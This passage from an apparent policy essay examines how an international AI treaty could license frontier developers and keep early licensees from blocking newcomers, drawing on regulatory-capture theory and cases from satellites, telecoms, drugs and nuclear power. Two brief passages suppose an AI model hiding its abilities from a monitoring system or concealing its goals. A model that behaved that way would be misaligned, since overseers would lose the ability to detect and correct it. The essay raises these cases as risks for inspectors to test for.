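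The United States would also struggle to pass a strict test of independence. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule, a senior Commerce official told enforcement staff to stop applying it, and BIS said it would formally repeal the rule later. An American president could presumably have an AI regulator ignore a treaty in the same way.

Chinese negotiators would have reason to worry that Washington might block the chips Dune needed. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear agreement it had made with Iran and other powers three years earlier, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. With AI, Washington would not need to leave the treaty, because it could block the chips while letting Dune keep its licence. Belfield's chip agreement would let American allies block them too. China would probably insist on receiving the chips before it accepted foreign inspectors, or on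 using its own chips.

### Licensing rivals together

Licensing developers in a matched pair would make each side less dependent on the other's promises. The licensing body would license one American and one Chinese developer on the same day, with the same ceiling and equally strict inspections. If Washington blocked chips for Dune, the Chinese licensee, the American licensee would have to stop training until the chips arrived. If Beijing turned away inspectors, both licensees would have to stop.

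The United States and China might both accept this, since neither would fall behind. Japan, India and the bridge powers would have more reason to object, because two countries would have guaranteed places and everyone else would compete for the rest. Some might start a joint project outside the treaty. The United States and China could punish them only if the two agreed on how.

A strict link between the licences would also discourage honest reporting, because American inspectors who found a fault at Dune would know that reporting it could shut down an American company. It would roughly double how often each developer was interrupted, since an accident at either would stop both. The link should therefore apply only when a government interferes. After an accident or a failed inspection, the licensing body would suspend the developer responsible and let the other continue.

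The pair may also be slow to start, since neither developer can begin until both qualify. Suppose an American developer has an 80% chance of qualifying by 2035 and a Chinese one has a 60% chance. If the two chances are independent, there is a 48% chance that both will qualify by then and a 44% chance that only one will. If only one qualified, its country would press the licensing body to relax the standard for the other so that its own developer could begin.

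### One licence per region

Regional balance would appeal to governments whose countries have no developer near the frontier, especially if each region's licensee shared its models with neighbouring countries. It would also give more countries a stake in enforcing the treaty. But the countries in a region seldom form a political unit. China, India and Japan would have to compete for a single Asian licence, and none of them would feel represented if another won. Any of the three might leave the treaty, and China and Japan could continue developing AI with the computing power they already had.

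Other regions might have no qualified developer. The licensing body would then have to leave those regions' places empty or lower its standard, and weak security in one region would endanger the others. The IAIO's offer to monitor companies would help countries that lack a regulator, but it would not give them a developer.

Shared ownership could spread the benefits with less risk. If India brought Brazil, France and Kenya into Cobalt as partners, one licence would serve four countries on four continents, and only one new set of weights would need protecting from theft. The four governments would need to agree in advance who could give orders to the laboratory, and to limit how many people each could place inside it.

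### A possible order for the first round

Published criteria are the fairest of the four options, but a lottery among qualified applicants could still exclude a country whose cooperation the treaty needs. In the example, there is a 43% chance that either the United States or China gets no licence. The following arrangement is an invented compromise that borrows from the matched pair.

The treaty would set the criteria, and a two-thirds vote would certify a country that met them. If the United States and China both had a qualified applicant, the first three licensees would have to be one American, one Chinese and one from another country. The licensing body would therefore reject the draw of Borealis, Cobalt and Elm, which has no Chinese developer. It would draw again from the four possible groups of Dune, one American company, and either Cobalt or Elm. Once those three had each completed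 a training run, the fourth licence would go to whichever of Cobalt and Elm had missed out.

All four countries would then have a licensee. The remaining American company would have to wait for the general opening, even if it was Aster, which had the highest score. That would be unfair to Aster, but every licensee would have passed the same inspections, and the United States would already have one developer in the first tier.

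If only the American or only the Chinese applicant had qualified by 2035, the licensing body could begin with Cobalt and Elm and make the qualified applicant wait up to two years. The wait would give that applicant's country a reason to help its rival qualify, for example by sharing designs for secure data centres. After two years, the qualified developer could start without its rival, and the other country would keep a reserved place until one of its applicants qualified. A government might make its own applicant fail on purpose to hold its rival back, but this would delay the rival by two years at most, while India and Japan trained models.

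## How early licensees come to oppose further opening

In the invented example, the general opening is due in 2040. By then Borealis, Cobalt, Dune and Elm hold the four licences, while Aster has waited five years despite having the highest inspection score, and six weaker applicants are also waiting. The licensees welcomed the end of the project's monopoly because it let them in, but the general opening would also admit their competitors.

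### How licensees gain a say over newcomers

The early licensees' influence starts with how few of them there are. A hospital that wants a near-frontier model but would rather not depend on the project has only four sellers to choose from, so each can charge more than it could in an open market.

Licensees also gain expertise that the licensing body needs. When officials begin drafting the public standard in 2038, almost everyone outside the project who has run a near-frontier model works for a licensee. The licensing body hires some of these people as inspectors and invites others to help with the draft. They describe the precautions they know, so the standard comes to resemble the way licensees already work. One clause might require applicants to have run a near-frontier model for three years without a serious incident. Only licensees could meet this reasonable-sounding requirement, because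 the treaty forbids other applicants to run such models.

As 2040 approaches, the licensees warn that newcomers lack experience and ask for a delay. Finke points out that a fixed deadline gives lobbyists a target. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because an engineer who has spent five years containing dangerous models may sincerely doubt that a beginner could do it.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually seek regulation and get most of the benefit from it. He reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, so an industry with enough political power will try to limit entry instead. When he wrote, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. More than 5,000 truckers a year were applying for federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers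 kept falling while the freight they carried grew immensely.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations, such as barbers in some states, obtained licensing laws earlier. They often did, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate the article with that idea.

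ProMarket (2021) finds Stigler's theory least convincing on how regulation begins and ends, since industries have often opposed new rules rather than sought them. The general opening would end a regulation that limits competition, so the theory gives good reason to expect licensees to resist it, but it is a poor guide to whether they would succeed.

### What a newcomer would cost

The Cournot model, a standard economic model of competition, shows how much licensees could lose from further opening. Each of *n* firms chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as their total sales, *Q*, rise. In suitable units, the profit on each sale is 1 − *Q*, so a firm that sells *q* earns *q*(1 − *Q*).

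A firm that sells slightly more makes a profit of 1 − *Q* per extra unit but loses *q* per extra unit because the price falls on everything it already sells. It stops expanding when the two are equal, at *q* = 1 − *Q*. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, so each sells 1/(*n* + 1) and makes a profit of 1/(*n* + 1)^2. Adding one more firm reduces each firm's profit to 1/(*n* + 2)^2.

The table sets the scale so that four licensees would each earn $1 billion a year.

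| Licensees before entry | Yearly profit of each | Yearly profit of each after one more enters | Loss to each | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.78 billion | $1.56 billion | 44% | $2.43 billion |
| 4 | $1 billion | $694 million | 31% | $1.22 billion |
| 8 | $309 million | $250 million | 19% | $469 million |

Existing licensees lose more from a new entrant when the tier is smaller. A third licensee costs each of the first two $1.22 billion a year, while a ninth costs each of the first eight $59 million. In every row of the table, the existing licensees together lose more than the newcomer earns, so they could afford to outspend it.

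When a fifth firm joins four, customers gain about $680 million a year from the lower price and the newcomer earns $694 million. Together, these gains exceed the licensees' loss of $1.22 billion. But if 10 million customers share the $680 million equally, each gets $68. Few would study AI licensing for that amount, let alone lobby about it. Stigler thought this was how small groups obtained policies that cost everyone else a little.

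A smaller tier can also organise more easily. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in the 1960s and summarised the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (Olson 2008). A firm that lobbies for its industry pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. If there are two firms, each gets half the benefit and can easily bargain with the other, whereas if there are ten, each gets a tenth and is more tempted to let the others pay.

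Suppose a campaign to delay the next licence by a year costs $400 million. If there are two licensees, either would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. If there are four, any two could split the cost and still gain. If there are eight, two refusals would end the campaign, because the other six would each have to pay $67 million to save $59 million.

Aster and the other applicants would find it harder to organise. Olson notes that established groups can often reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. A doctors' association, for example, can offer its members insurance and referrals. People trying to enter a closed industry almost never have anything similar to offer.

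*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that larger groups can still be more likely to win if giving becomes harder the more each member gives. In the model, this always happens if doubling a person's contribution makes it at least twice as hard to give a little more. Volunteers are more likely to meet this condition because their time is limited. Companies that lobby with money may not meet it, and Esteban and Ray expect such lobbies to be narrow and small.

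The general opening would reduce the licensees' profits much more than one extra licence would. If all seven waiting applicants entered and were as efficient as the licensees, each licensee's annual profit would fall by 83%, from $1 billion to $174 million. Delaying the opening by a year would therefore be worth $3.3 billion to the four licensees together.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If licensees sold identical products, had chips to spare and competed only on price, two of them would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so they would gain nothing by excluding a third. A shortage of chips makes the Cournot version more realistic. Growth would also reduce what existing licensees lose when another enters. If the market were 44% larger, four licensees could admit a fifth and each earn as much as before, although they would earn more still by keeping it out.

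### Reformers who stopped halfway

Eastern Europe's experience after communism suggests that the first licensees, as early winners, may weaken support for the general opening. Governments could expect the first tier to build that support instead, since a few successful licensees would show that outsiders can be trusted.

*Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) found that the most persistent obstruction to the move to a market economy came from people who had already gained from it. Many economists had expected the people who lost jobs and subsidies to stop the move. Some managers of state companies could buy oil and gas at subsidised prices and sell it abroad at world prices. Commercial bankers made large profits from distorted financial markets and opposed measures to stabilise the economy. Local officials kept new firms out of their regions to protect monopolies from which they took a share.

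These winners had supported the first reforms and did not want communism back, but they wanted reform to stop at the point where their profits were highest. Further reform would have made the economy more efficient, but their share of that gain would have been smaller than the special profits they would have lost. Reform also required many separate decisions between elections, when a few well-connected people had more influence than voters.

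Hellman compared four groups of countries, leaving out those at war.

| Extent of reform | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in output from 1989 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced | 18% | 19% |
| Fairly advanced | 43% | 35% |
| Limited | 53% | 43% |
| Slowest | 30% | 28% |

Countries that stopped partway did worse on both measures than either those that reformed thoroughly or those that barely reformed. Hellman cautions that these figures cannot show what caused what. A country with powerful insiders might have had both partial reform and a deep recession for other reasons. He also found that countries with greater political rights had reformed further, which he attributes partly to the losers' ability to restrain the winners.

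A developer may campaign sincerely to end the project's monopoly, then campaign just as hard against further opening once it has a licence. Its early support for opening therefore gives a licensing body weak evidence of what it will do later.

### Intelsat's private rivals

MacAskill based his draft treaty on Intelsat, which eventually faced competitors. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. In March 1983, a company called Orion asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to run its own international system. By May 1985, according to the FCC, five more companies had pending applications, including Pan American Satellite, later known as PanAmSat.

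Would-be entrants such as Orion also lobbied. Roberts (1983), a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, called Orion's plan "the first breach in the profitable Intelsat monopoly" in a memo titled *Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting*. A friend of President Reagan had asked whether Orion's people could meet a senior official to discuss how the government would reach its decision, and the planned reply was no.

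A year later, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* (1984) declared that the national interest required separate satellite systems. Intelsat still had considerable protection. GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that a new satellite company had to consult Intelsat to ensure that it would not cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Many of Intelsat's owners were also the national regulators who decided whether competitors could serve their countries. Some licensed only ground stations that used Intelsat's satellites.

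The United States at first barred the new companies from carrying calls that connected to the public telephone network. It lifted the limits in stages and planned to remove the last of them by January 1997. In the meantime, fibre-optic cables, which served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, took much of the telephone business. The owners of a protected technology may therefore lose their market to another technology, as AI licensees could if cheaper training methods spread.

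PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Once established, it sometimes asked regulators to restrain other companies. Its *Reply to Opposition of Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc* (1995) opposed a licence for Hughes, the largest American domestic satellite operator, and proposed that no company hold more than five orbital positions. Hughes was already well established, so a limit on its size could have helped smaller entrants as well as PanAmSat.

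A clearer example is the FCC's proposal to let domestic and international satellite companies enter each other's markets. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing* (1996) reports that everyone who commented supported a single set of rules. But PanAmSat wanted the limits on its own domestic business lifted, while domestic companies would need explicit permission to enter its market during a transition period. GE, a domestic operator, also objected, arguing that companies like PanAmSat had better access to foreign countries. Both companies supported competition in general but wanted protection from the competitors they feared. The FCC found neither argument persuasive and opened both markets without delay.

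A year later, the FCC considered whether to admit satellites licensed by other countries. PanAmSat, Orion and a third private operator, Columbia, supported a presumption in favour of admission, according to the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Regulatory Policies to Allow Non-U.S. Licensed Space Stations* (1997). But all three wanted a separate inquiry before the FCC admitted Intelsat and its affiliates to the American domestic market. The FCC refused to hold one, but it agreed that Intelsat's privileges could distort competition. Intelsat paid no income tax and had broad immunity from lawsuits. By the mid-1990s, its competitors were also calling for its privatisation so that everyone could compete on equal terms, according to a record of hearings in the U.S. House of Representatives.

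PanAmSat's behaviour only partly fits Stigler's theory. It sought delay when domestic companies threatened its business but supported the entry of many foreign ones. One reason may be that other countries had promised to admit American satellites in return. AI licensees would have less to gain from the general opening, because a near-frontier licence would already let them sell abroad.

Early entrants can also disappear by merging. PanAmSat had done more than any other company to challenge Intelsat's monopoly. Intelsat, by then private, applied to the FCC to take over PanAmSat's licences and completed the purchase in 2006. In a 2007 report, the FCC found that four operators, including Intelsat and PanAmSat, had held 80% of the active capacity on American domestic satellites, but it still considered the market effectively competitive.

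### Britain's two telephone companies

In November 1983, the British government decided that only British Telecom (BT) and the much smaller Mercury could run national fixed telephone networks. The policy gave them a protected period, and a minister confirmed in Parliament that no review would begin before November 1990 (Hansard, 1988).

The government had hoped that Mercury would force BT to improve. Near the end of the period, *Choice still means faults on the line* (Horten, 1989) reported critics' complaints that neither company was providing the service people wanted.

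The review began on time, and in November 1990 ministers proposed to grant new licences unless there was a specific reason to refuse. Tech Monitor suggested that the proposal would disappoint both BT and Mercury. Mercury, which the government had licensed to break BT's monopoly, now also stood to lose from more competition. According to Hansard (1990), the minister also proposed to keep BT out of television entertainment for up to ten years to give cable companies time to invest.

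The British government ended BT and Mercury's domestic duopoly in March 1991. By July, it had received five formal applications and more than 20 strong expressions of interest (Hansard 1991). Whatever the two firms told ministers in private, they lost their protection at home. But the opening was partial at first, because they kept their exclusive right to run international lines until 1996.

Permission to enter did not produce immediate competition. The Financial Times' *Duopoly challenge in UK telephone services* (1992) reports that a venture owned by the electricity company National Grid expected to need up to two years to start a telephone service. Its leaders had been senior managers at BT and at Cable and Wireless, Mercury's parent company, so a competitor gained expertise that had helped the established companies. Aster might likewise hire engineers from the four licensees, unless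 their contracts or secrecy laws prevented it.

New telephone companies also needed BT's cooperation, because their customers would want to call people on its network. Hansard (1991) shows that the regulator took stronger powers over these connections and over telephone numbers. An established company that can no longer keep others out by law may still be able to make entry slow and expensive.

AI licensees could present their interests as a matter of public safety, which BT and Mercury could not easily do. A badly run telephone company can inconvenience its customers, but nobody thought a third one in Britain might cause a catastrophe.

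### China's expanding register

China has already approved AI companies in batches. Its rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, and developers needed official approval before offering such services to the public. Baidu and SenseTime were among the first group to launch, at the end of that month. They would have been well placed to close the market if early approval were enough to do so.

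Many other companies followed the first ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 64 services by the end of 2023 and added 238 in 2024. In May 2024, several large companies cut their prices sharply, and Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%. The first companies may have had an advantage in attracting users, but they had no lasting scarcity of approved services to defend.

The Chinese system never fixed the number of approvals. Officials mainly checked the content a service might show the public, especially about politics, and a company could train a model before officials approved its release. Local governments also had reasons to help their own companies through the process. A late applicant therefore had official support that Aster might lack, because Aster was the second American company in a tier with one American place.

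China's experience is encouraging evidence that approval in batches need not lead to a closed market. It is weaker evidence about a first tier, because China was trying to expand its AI industry, whereas a treaty that limits licences for fear of theft or accidents gives licensees a respectable argument for keeping the limit.

### What AI companies do now

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Critics had suspected that his original proposal was an attempt to burden competitors. His later testimony suggests that a leading company may prefer no licence at all if it can stay ahead without one.

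For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen said that industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about its influence on academics, and nine about its control of information. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. These opinions do not measure how often the influence worked. They also describe an industry that had no limited set of licences to protect, and its interests could change once it had such licences.

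*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urges governments to avoid creating a regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. Yet it also recommends that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, consult the leading AI companies, along with foreign companies, chip makers and independent testers, when it drafts guidelines on acceptable risk. Otherwise, CAISI would write the guidelines without the people who know most about the systems.

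That dependence may be greatest in new technical fields. Fist and colleagues estimate that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on ways to verify AI agreements. If a few licensees hired most of them, the licensing body would have trouble finding an expert with no interest in the outcome.

Other companies may lobby for newcomers. Fist and colleagues mention a letter led by Nvidia in support of models with published weights. Nvidia, which sells chips, would normally benefit from having more developers as customers. Under the treaty, chip makers, cloud companies and large buyers of AI could give Aster some of the resources it lacks. Stigler found a similar effect in the licensing of veterinarians. They obtained licensing laws later in states with more livestock per rural resident, where their customers had more reason to resist.

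Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 US midterm elections. By early that year, Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed strict state laws on AI, had raised more than $100 million, with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who favoured stronger safeguards.

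These donors' spending shows that the industry can raise large sums when a law matters to it. It is not evidence of a campaign to keep out newcomers, because the donors were fighting about how strict the rules should be. In the Cournot example, the four licensees together would lose about $120 million in 13 days if all seven applicants entered. The split between the donors is also a reason for hope, since licensees that disagree about safety might also disagree about whether to admit newcomers.

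### When the warning is true

The licensees' warnings about newcomers may be correct. They have seen how near-frontier models fail, and they know which seemingly adequate precautions don't work in practice. They would also suffer from other developers' mistakes, because one serious accident could lead governments to suspend every licence. A licensing body that dismissed their warnings as lobbying would lose some of its best information.

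A licensee's warning about an applicant is weaker evidence when the licensee has something to gain from it. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have a serious flaw, and licensees correctly report 18 of them but also raise the alarm about 48 of the 80 sound applicants. Only 27% of their warnings would be right. If they raised false alarms about only 8 sound applicants, 69% would be right. Even a 27% chance of a serious flaw is high enough to justify an inspection, but it would be a poor reason to refuse an application without one.

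Officials should first check whether the danger also exists at the licensee's own laboratory. Suppose that in 2039 Borealis warns that Aster's monitoring system can miss a model that is hiding its abilities. Borealis uses Aster's methods, so it probably has the same flaw. If Borealis reports the problem in both laboratories and stops using its own model until engineers fix the flaw, its warning is more likely to be sincere, because Borealis suffers from it too. If it asks officials only to reject Aster, they should still test the monitoring system, starting at Borealis, where a dangerous model is already running.

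Officials should also ask whether the proposed rule is stricter for developers who pose more danger or for those who compete more with the early licensees. Heavy trucks could damage roads, and in the early 1930s American states limited their weight. Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. A heavy truck does the same damage however many stations it serves, but trucks running between stations competed with the railways.

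A rule can be sound even though it benefits the companies that propose it. In the 1996 satellite case, AT&T and Hughes wanted every applicant to prove that it had full financing before receiving a licence, which wealthy companies could do more easily than new ones. AT&T and Hughes argued that applicants without money might occupy scarce orbital positions and keep out companies that were ready to build. The FCC agreed, but it let applicants ask for an exemption where orbital positions were plentiful, which made the rule less useful as a barrier where the reason for it didn't apply.

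For AI, a demand for three years' experience with near-frontier models should prompt a similar question. If licensees worry that newcomers would miss early signs of trouble, the planted problems in Aster's supervised trials would test for that. Because only a licence can provide the experience, a licensee that rejects every other test is asking for a permanent monopoly, while one that accepts the trials is probably worried about competence.

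The timing of a warning also provides some evidence of its reliability. If Borealis reported a flaw in 2036, when Aster was years from getting a licence, that report deserves more trust than one first made a month before the general opening. A late warning can still be true, since a new model may reveal a previously unknown danger, but Borealis should then be able to give inspectors records showing when it made the discovery. The inspectors can repeat the experiment on Aster's system and all four licensees' systems, using staff who have never worked for any of these companies.

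If the flaw is real and everyone has it, delaying the general opening while the four licensees carried on as before would leave the existing danger in place and protect their profits. The licensing body would have to restrict the licensees too until they had repaired their systems. A licensee that still favoured a delay under those restrictions would be easier to believe.

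## Licence terms that keep the way open for later developers

The member states will have the most influence over Borealis, Cobalt, Dune and Elm in 2035, just before they grant the licences. The four developers would then accept terms they would fight in 2040, when they had profits to protect. The treaty and the first licences should therefore contain the rules that will later let in Aster and the other applicants. Such rules can easily go wrong. American drug law promised early entrants six months of protection, which some could use to hold up competitors for years.

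### Six months that could last for years

A company that develops a medicine usually holds patents that keep cheaper copies, called generics, off the market. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic manufacturer can apply to sell its copy before those patents expire if it declares that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. The patent owner often responds by suing. If it does so within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has to withhold approval for 30 months while the case goes on.

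As a reward for filing such a challenge first, a manufacturer gets 180 days of sales before the FDA can approve later challengers' generics. The Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc* (2013) cites an estimate that this can be worth several hundred million dollars. But if the first challenger postpones its launch, the 180 days don't begin and the others stay blocked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, examined 20 settlements of these lawsuits from 1992 to 2000. The FTC reported in 2002 that 14 could have delayed the start of the 180 days, and therefore the entry of every later generic.

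The FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains the six ways that Congress created in 2003 for a first challenger to forfeit its exclusivity. One is failing to market the drug by a deadline, which is the later of two dates. The first date is either 30 months after the application or 75 days after approval, whichever is earlier. The second is 75 days after an event such as a final court ruling that the patents are invalid or not infringed. In the FDA's example, a company applied in June 2009, which set the first date at 1 December 2011. A court ruled against the patent on 1 January 2013, so the company had until 17 March 2013 to start selling. Without a ruling or a similar event, this rule would have set no deadline.

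A patent owner and its challenger can therefore avoid the deadline by settling before a court rules, unless another generic company wins a case of its own. Even such a win may not trigger the deadline. In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered the case of Norwich, a company that wanted to sell the antibiotic rifaximin. Norwich had won on every patent but one, which covered a use it had left out of its application. *A Costly 180* (Dickos, Koblitz and Karst, 2026) explains that the first challenger, Actavis, did not forfeit its exclusivity by failing to market the drug, because no court had ruled against the remaining patent.

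Congress also wanted companies to forfeit their exclusivity if a final decision found that they had made agreements that broke competition law. As of January 2017, the FDA had never applied this rule.

The leading case on such agreements also involved Actavis. In 2003, it challenged a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone drug sold by Solvay. In a 2006 settlement, Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, but the FTC argued that those services had little value.

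Paying one challenger to go away normally attracts others, but the Supreme Court explained why this was less likely with generic drugs. Later challengers could not get the 180 days of exclusivity, and a lawsuit would make them wait about 30 months for approval. Paying the first challenger therefore removed the company with the strongest reason to fight. The court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate competition law, but it told judges to weigh each case instead of presuming the payments illegal.

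Companies changed their behaviour after the ruling. According to FTC staff, 40–50% of settlements in fiscal years 2006 and 2007 included payments to the challenger, after some courts had tolerated them. In fiscal year 2016, only one of 232 settlements contained either of the most commonly challenged kinds of payment. The number of settlements reached a record, although the industry had warned that the ruling would make it harder to settle. Companies also found less obvious favours to offer. In filings from fiscal years 2018 to 2021, FTC staff found 23 agreements, covering eight drugs, that limited how much the generic company could sell, which gives it little reason to cut its price if the limit is low enough.

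The FDA has proposed that the exclusivity should block other companies only once the first challenger starts selling, according to FDA Law Blog's *B-B-B-B-Bad to the Bone*. The generic industry's trade association, AAM, opposes any change. Its *Hatch Waxman 180 Day Exclusivity Incentive Accelerates Patient Access First Generics* (2024) argues that a smaller or less predictable reward would lead to fewer patent challenges. That is a reasonable worry for medicines, because the first challenger may pay for a lawsuit that opens the market to all its competitors. An AI licensee takes no comparable risk for later applicants, so it doesn't need a guaranteed period without new competitors.

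AI licensees could also pay a competitor to stay out of the market. In the Cournot example, Aster's entry would cost the four licensees $1.22 billion a year and earn Aster $694 million. If they paid Aster $900 million a year to stay out, all five companies would be better off, but customers would miss out on lower prices. The payment would achieve much less if six other applicants could enter anyway. The licensing body should therefore never let one applicant hold up those behind it in the queue.

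### A fixed date or a safety test

The simplest protection against delay is to set dates in the treaty. The licensing body would have to accept applications from January 2039 and let successful applicants start training in January 2040. Aster could then raise money and build a secure data centre before training starts.

Each applicant would still have to meet the published standard, so an unsafe developer would not get a licence just because the date had arrived. But the standard might miss a new danger, or there might be too few inspectors for eleven developers. If each developer had a 5% annual risk of a theft or serious accident, going from four developers to eleven would more than double the yearly chance of at least one. Licensees could also keep new developers out without changing the date, by persuading governments to cut the inspection budget so that nobody has time to read the applications.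 The treaty should therefore require licence fees to fund the inspectors.

The treaty might include a safety condition, under which the general opening begins only once the licensing body is satisfied that more developers would not create an unacceptable risk. This avoids opening at a bad moment. But it is nearly impossible to prove that the risk is acceptable, because applicants would need hundreds of accident-free runs, which they can't make without a licence.

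Licensees, by contrast, would need to raise only one plausible new doubt a year to keep the field closed. If each doubt had an 80% chance of keeping it closed for another year, the field would have a 33% chance of still being closed after five years, even if opening it had been safe all along.

A compromise is to open on the date unless an independent panel publishes a specific objection.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is unclear | How licensees could exploit it |
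|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic date | Opponents must convince governments to amend the treaty | The field opens | Leave the licensing body short of inspectors |
| Safety condition | Newcomers must show that opening is safe | The field stays closed | Keep raising doubts |
| Opening unless a panel objects | The panel must show a specific danger | The field opens | Influence the panel, or hold back evidence until the last moment |

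The licensees should bear the burden of proof, because they have most of the evidence. If the field opens to later developers only once this is shown to be safe, licensees gain by publicising problems and keeping quiet about solutions. If it opens by default, they have to present their evidence for keeping it closed in time for others to check it.

This argument is weaker for dangers that leave little evidence, such as a model that hides its goals. Opening by default therefore suits only models no more capable than those the licensees have already run for several years. A developer that wants to train a more capable model should still have to prove it can do so safely.

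The compromise could work as follows. The details are invented.

1. The general opening begins on 1 January 2040 unless a panel of seven publishes a finding against it by 1 October 2039.
2. The finding must describe a danger, give evidence that inspectors have reproduced, and explain why the entry standard does not deal with it and what would.
3. The finding expires after 12 months. Another one needs fresh evidence that the danger remains, and five votes instead of four.
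4. If the danger comes from the number of developers, the panel must let in as many as inspectors can supervise, such as two a year.
5. After two findings, the field can stay completely closed only if the existing licensees stop training new models too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that opening to later developers in 2040 would be unsafe. An automatic date would leave that risk unchanged, while a panel that caught 90% of real dangers would reduce it to 2%. If the panel also objected in 10% of the cases where opening was safe, there would be an 8% chance of a needless one-year delay. A new panel with the same error rate would cut the chance of a needless second year to 0.8%, provided it did not repeat the old panel's mistakes, so its members should be different people.

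The fifth rule makes a long delay expensive for the companies most likely to want one, and it still allows a permanent halt if the danger is serious enough. But customers and governments would press the panel not to stop the licensees, and the panel might avoid stopping them by letting newcomers in too early.

Member states could nominate the panel's candidates and draw the members by lot. Members should not have earned money from the project, a licensee or an applicant in the previous five years. Licences should require licensees to report any new danger within 30 days of finding it, to keep them from holding back bad news until September 2039.

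### Fresh vetting at renewal

If licences had no end date, the licensing body would have to prove that a licensee had done something wrong before removing it. With five-year licences, Borealis would have to qualify again in 2040, under the same standard as Aster. Any requirement Borealis had recommended for newcomers would then apply to it too.

Short licences discourage investment. A $5 billion data centre has to earn back $1 billion a year under a five-year licence, but only $500 million a year under a ten-year one. A licensee that expected to lose its licence might also neglect safety in its last year. The licensing body could reduce both problems by deciding on renewals a year early and letting an unsuccessful licensee keep serving customers, under inspection, with models that inspectors had already approved. A licensee could try to secure renewal by becoming hard to replace, so its licence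 should require it to help customers move to other suppliers.

Renewal is also a good time to check whether a licensee has used its position to shut out competitors. The United States once checked for this when it licensed nuclear reactors.

Until 1954, the US government held the country's nuclear knowledge, which taxpayers had paid for. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Alabama Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1983) that Congress did not want companies that had worked with the government to keep an unfair head start once private firms could enter the industry. Aster, which built the project's models, would have a similar advantage.

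In 1970, Congress strengthened its safeguards by requiring the regulator, which later became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to decide whether a reactor licence would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If the regulator found a reasonable probability of this, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions. The NRC (1999) explained that Congress had feared the high cost of reactors would let large utilities monopolise nuclear power.

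Alabama Power could generate more than 6,000 megawatts, while a nearby cooperative could generate 137. The company had threatened to cut off the cooperative's supply if it won a contract to serve a military base. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Alabama Power to offer the cooperative a fairly priced share in its new Farley nuclear plant and the use of its transmission lines. The share came to about 4–6% and gave the cooperative no say in running the plant. The appeals court called the forced sale extreme but upheld it.

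The review took far too long. Alabama Power applied in October 1969 and received its construction permits in August 1972, before the competition question was resolved. An NRC chronology shows that the plant began commercial operation in December 1977, three and a half years before the final decision on the conditions.

The conditions also needed enforcement. In 1980, NRC staff found that a Mississippi utility was not giving smaller competitors the access to power lines, wholesale electricity and the Grand Gulf nuclear plant that its licence required. The utility later changed its policies.

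The antitrust review never covered everything, and it shrank over time. In 1993, a court held that the NRC did not have to repeat the review when renewing a licence, according to ELR's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993). The NRC (2000) then stopped asking for competition information when an operating plant's licence changed hands. In 2005, Congress ended the reviews for future reactors, though existing licence conditions remained. The NRC's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005) says that other agencies could by then deal with anticompetitive behaviour by nuclear power companies. That reason would be weaker for an international AI scheme, because there is no global competition authority to take over.

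An AI version should cover renewals and changes of ownership as well as first licences, and should finish before training begins. Standard conditions would be quicker than a long hearing about each licensee's past. For example, Borealis might have to rent newcomers separate, locked space in its secure data centre at cost. It could still obstruct them with slow repairs, so inspectors would need to compare the service newcomers received with the service Borealis gave its own engineers.

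### Deciding on newcomers

Licensees should be able to give evidence about an applicant but have no vote on whether to admit it. Keeping them out of the decision is hard, though, because their governments vote. The United States, China, India and Japan would each have a licensee in 2040, and if those four countries together held more than a third of the votes, they could block any decision that needed two-thirds.

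Member states should therefore vote on the rules and leave individual applications to the licensing body's staff. A government might then have to accept a licence for a company it distrusts. Licensees could also regain influence through former employees, so no official should judge an application within three years of working for a licensee. This rule would make qualified officials scarce, so the licensing body would have to train its own, perhaps using the project's older models.

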